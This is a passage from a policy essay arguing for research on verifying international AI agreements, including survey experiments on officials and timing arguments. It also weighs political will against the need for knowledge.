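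The July 2026 statement asked for government support, but there is little sign of it so far. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, responded with 23 recommendations, including that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. As of early December, no funder appears to have announced a programme specifically on coordination since the statement. Surveys of beliefs, studies of penalties and exercises with officials are probably the most neglected parts of this research, although they need no new hardware.

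### Is political will the real bottleneck?

Some people will think that most of this research is irrelevant, because governments and companies know enough to slow down but don't want to. The nuclear case strongly supports this view, since a complete test ban came more than 25 years after seismologists could have monitored one. Casper and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

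They are right about several of the shortfalls. Two governments don't need a study to name the offices that will receive warnings, and a company doesn't need one to publish a conclusion from its audit. If they still haven't done these things in a year, a lack of knowledge will not be a good reason.

But political will depends partly on knowledge. An official who would accept a limit if China kept it may oppose one because nobody can tell whether China would. A survey could measure how common this is. Researchers would describe the same agreement to every official, but tell each one, at random, that inspectors would catch 50, 90 or 99 percent of breaches. If support were the same at every level, the critics would be right, and money for verification would do more good elsewhere. If support rose with the detection rate, say from 30 percent to 60, better verification would create political will.

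Another reason to start the research now is that it may take longer than the political opportunity to use it lasts. Barnett and Scher want the means for a halt to exist before the political will does, so that governments can act "if and when" it appears. Suppose a serious accident makes an agreement possible for 18 months, and verification takes five years to develop, as Harack and colleagues estimated for known data centres. Research started after the accident would finish too late, but research started today would be ready in time if the accident came at least three and a half years from now. If the chance of such an accident is 10 percent each year, there is a 69 percent chance that none happens in those three and a half years.

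That calculation also supports simpler methods. If the first accident comes next year, five-year projects won't help, but protections for whistleblowers and an agreed list of incidents might. AI progress could also make a five-year project obsolete before it finishes. A sensible programme would therefore fund some work that could support an agreement within a year, even if the results were less reliable.

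The opposite danger is that research becomes a reason for delay. Askell and colleagues report that some actors have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on them. Anyone who benefits from the absence of rules can keep asking for more research first, and researchers who depend on grants have little reason to object.

The best protection is to adopt simple rules now and improve them later, as governments did in 1963 when they banned the nuclear tests they could detect and kept working on the rest. Research should have a deadline too, and governments should say in advance what they will do if it ends without a clear answer. For instance, they could agree that a temporary rule requiring developers to report near misses will become permanent unless a review shows that it does more harm than good.
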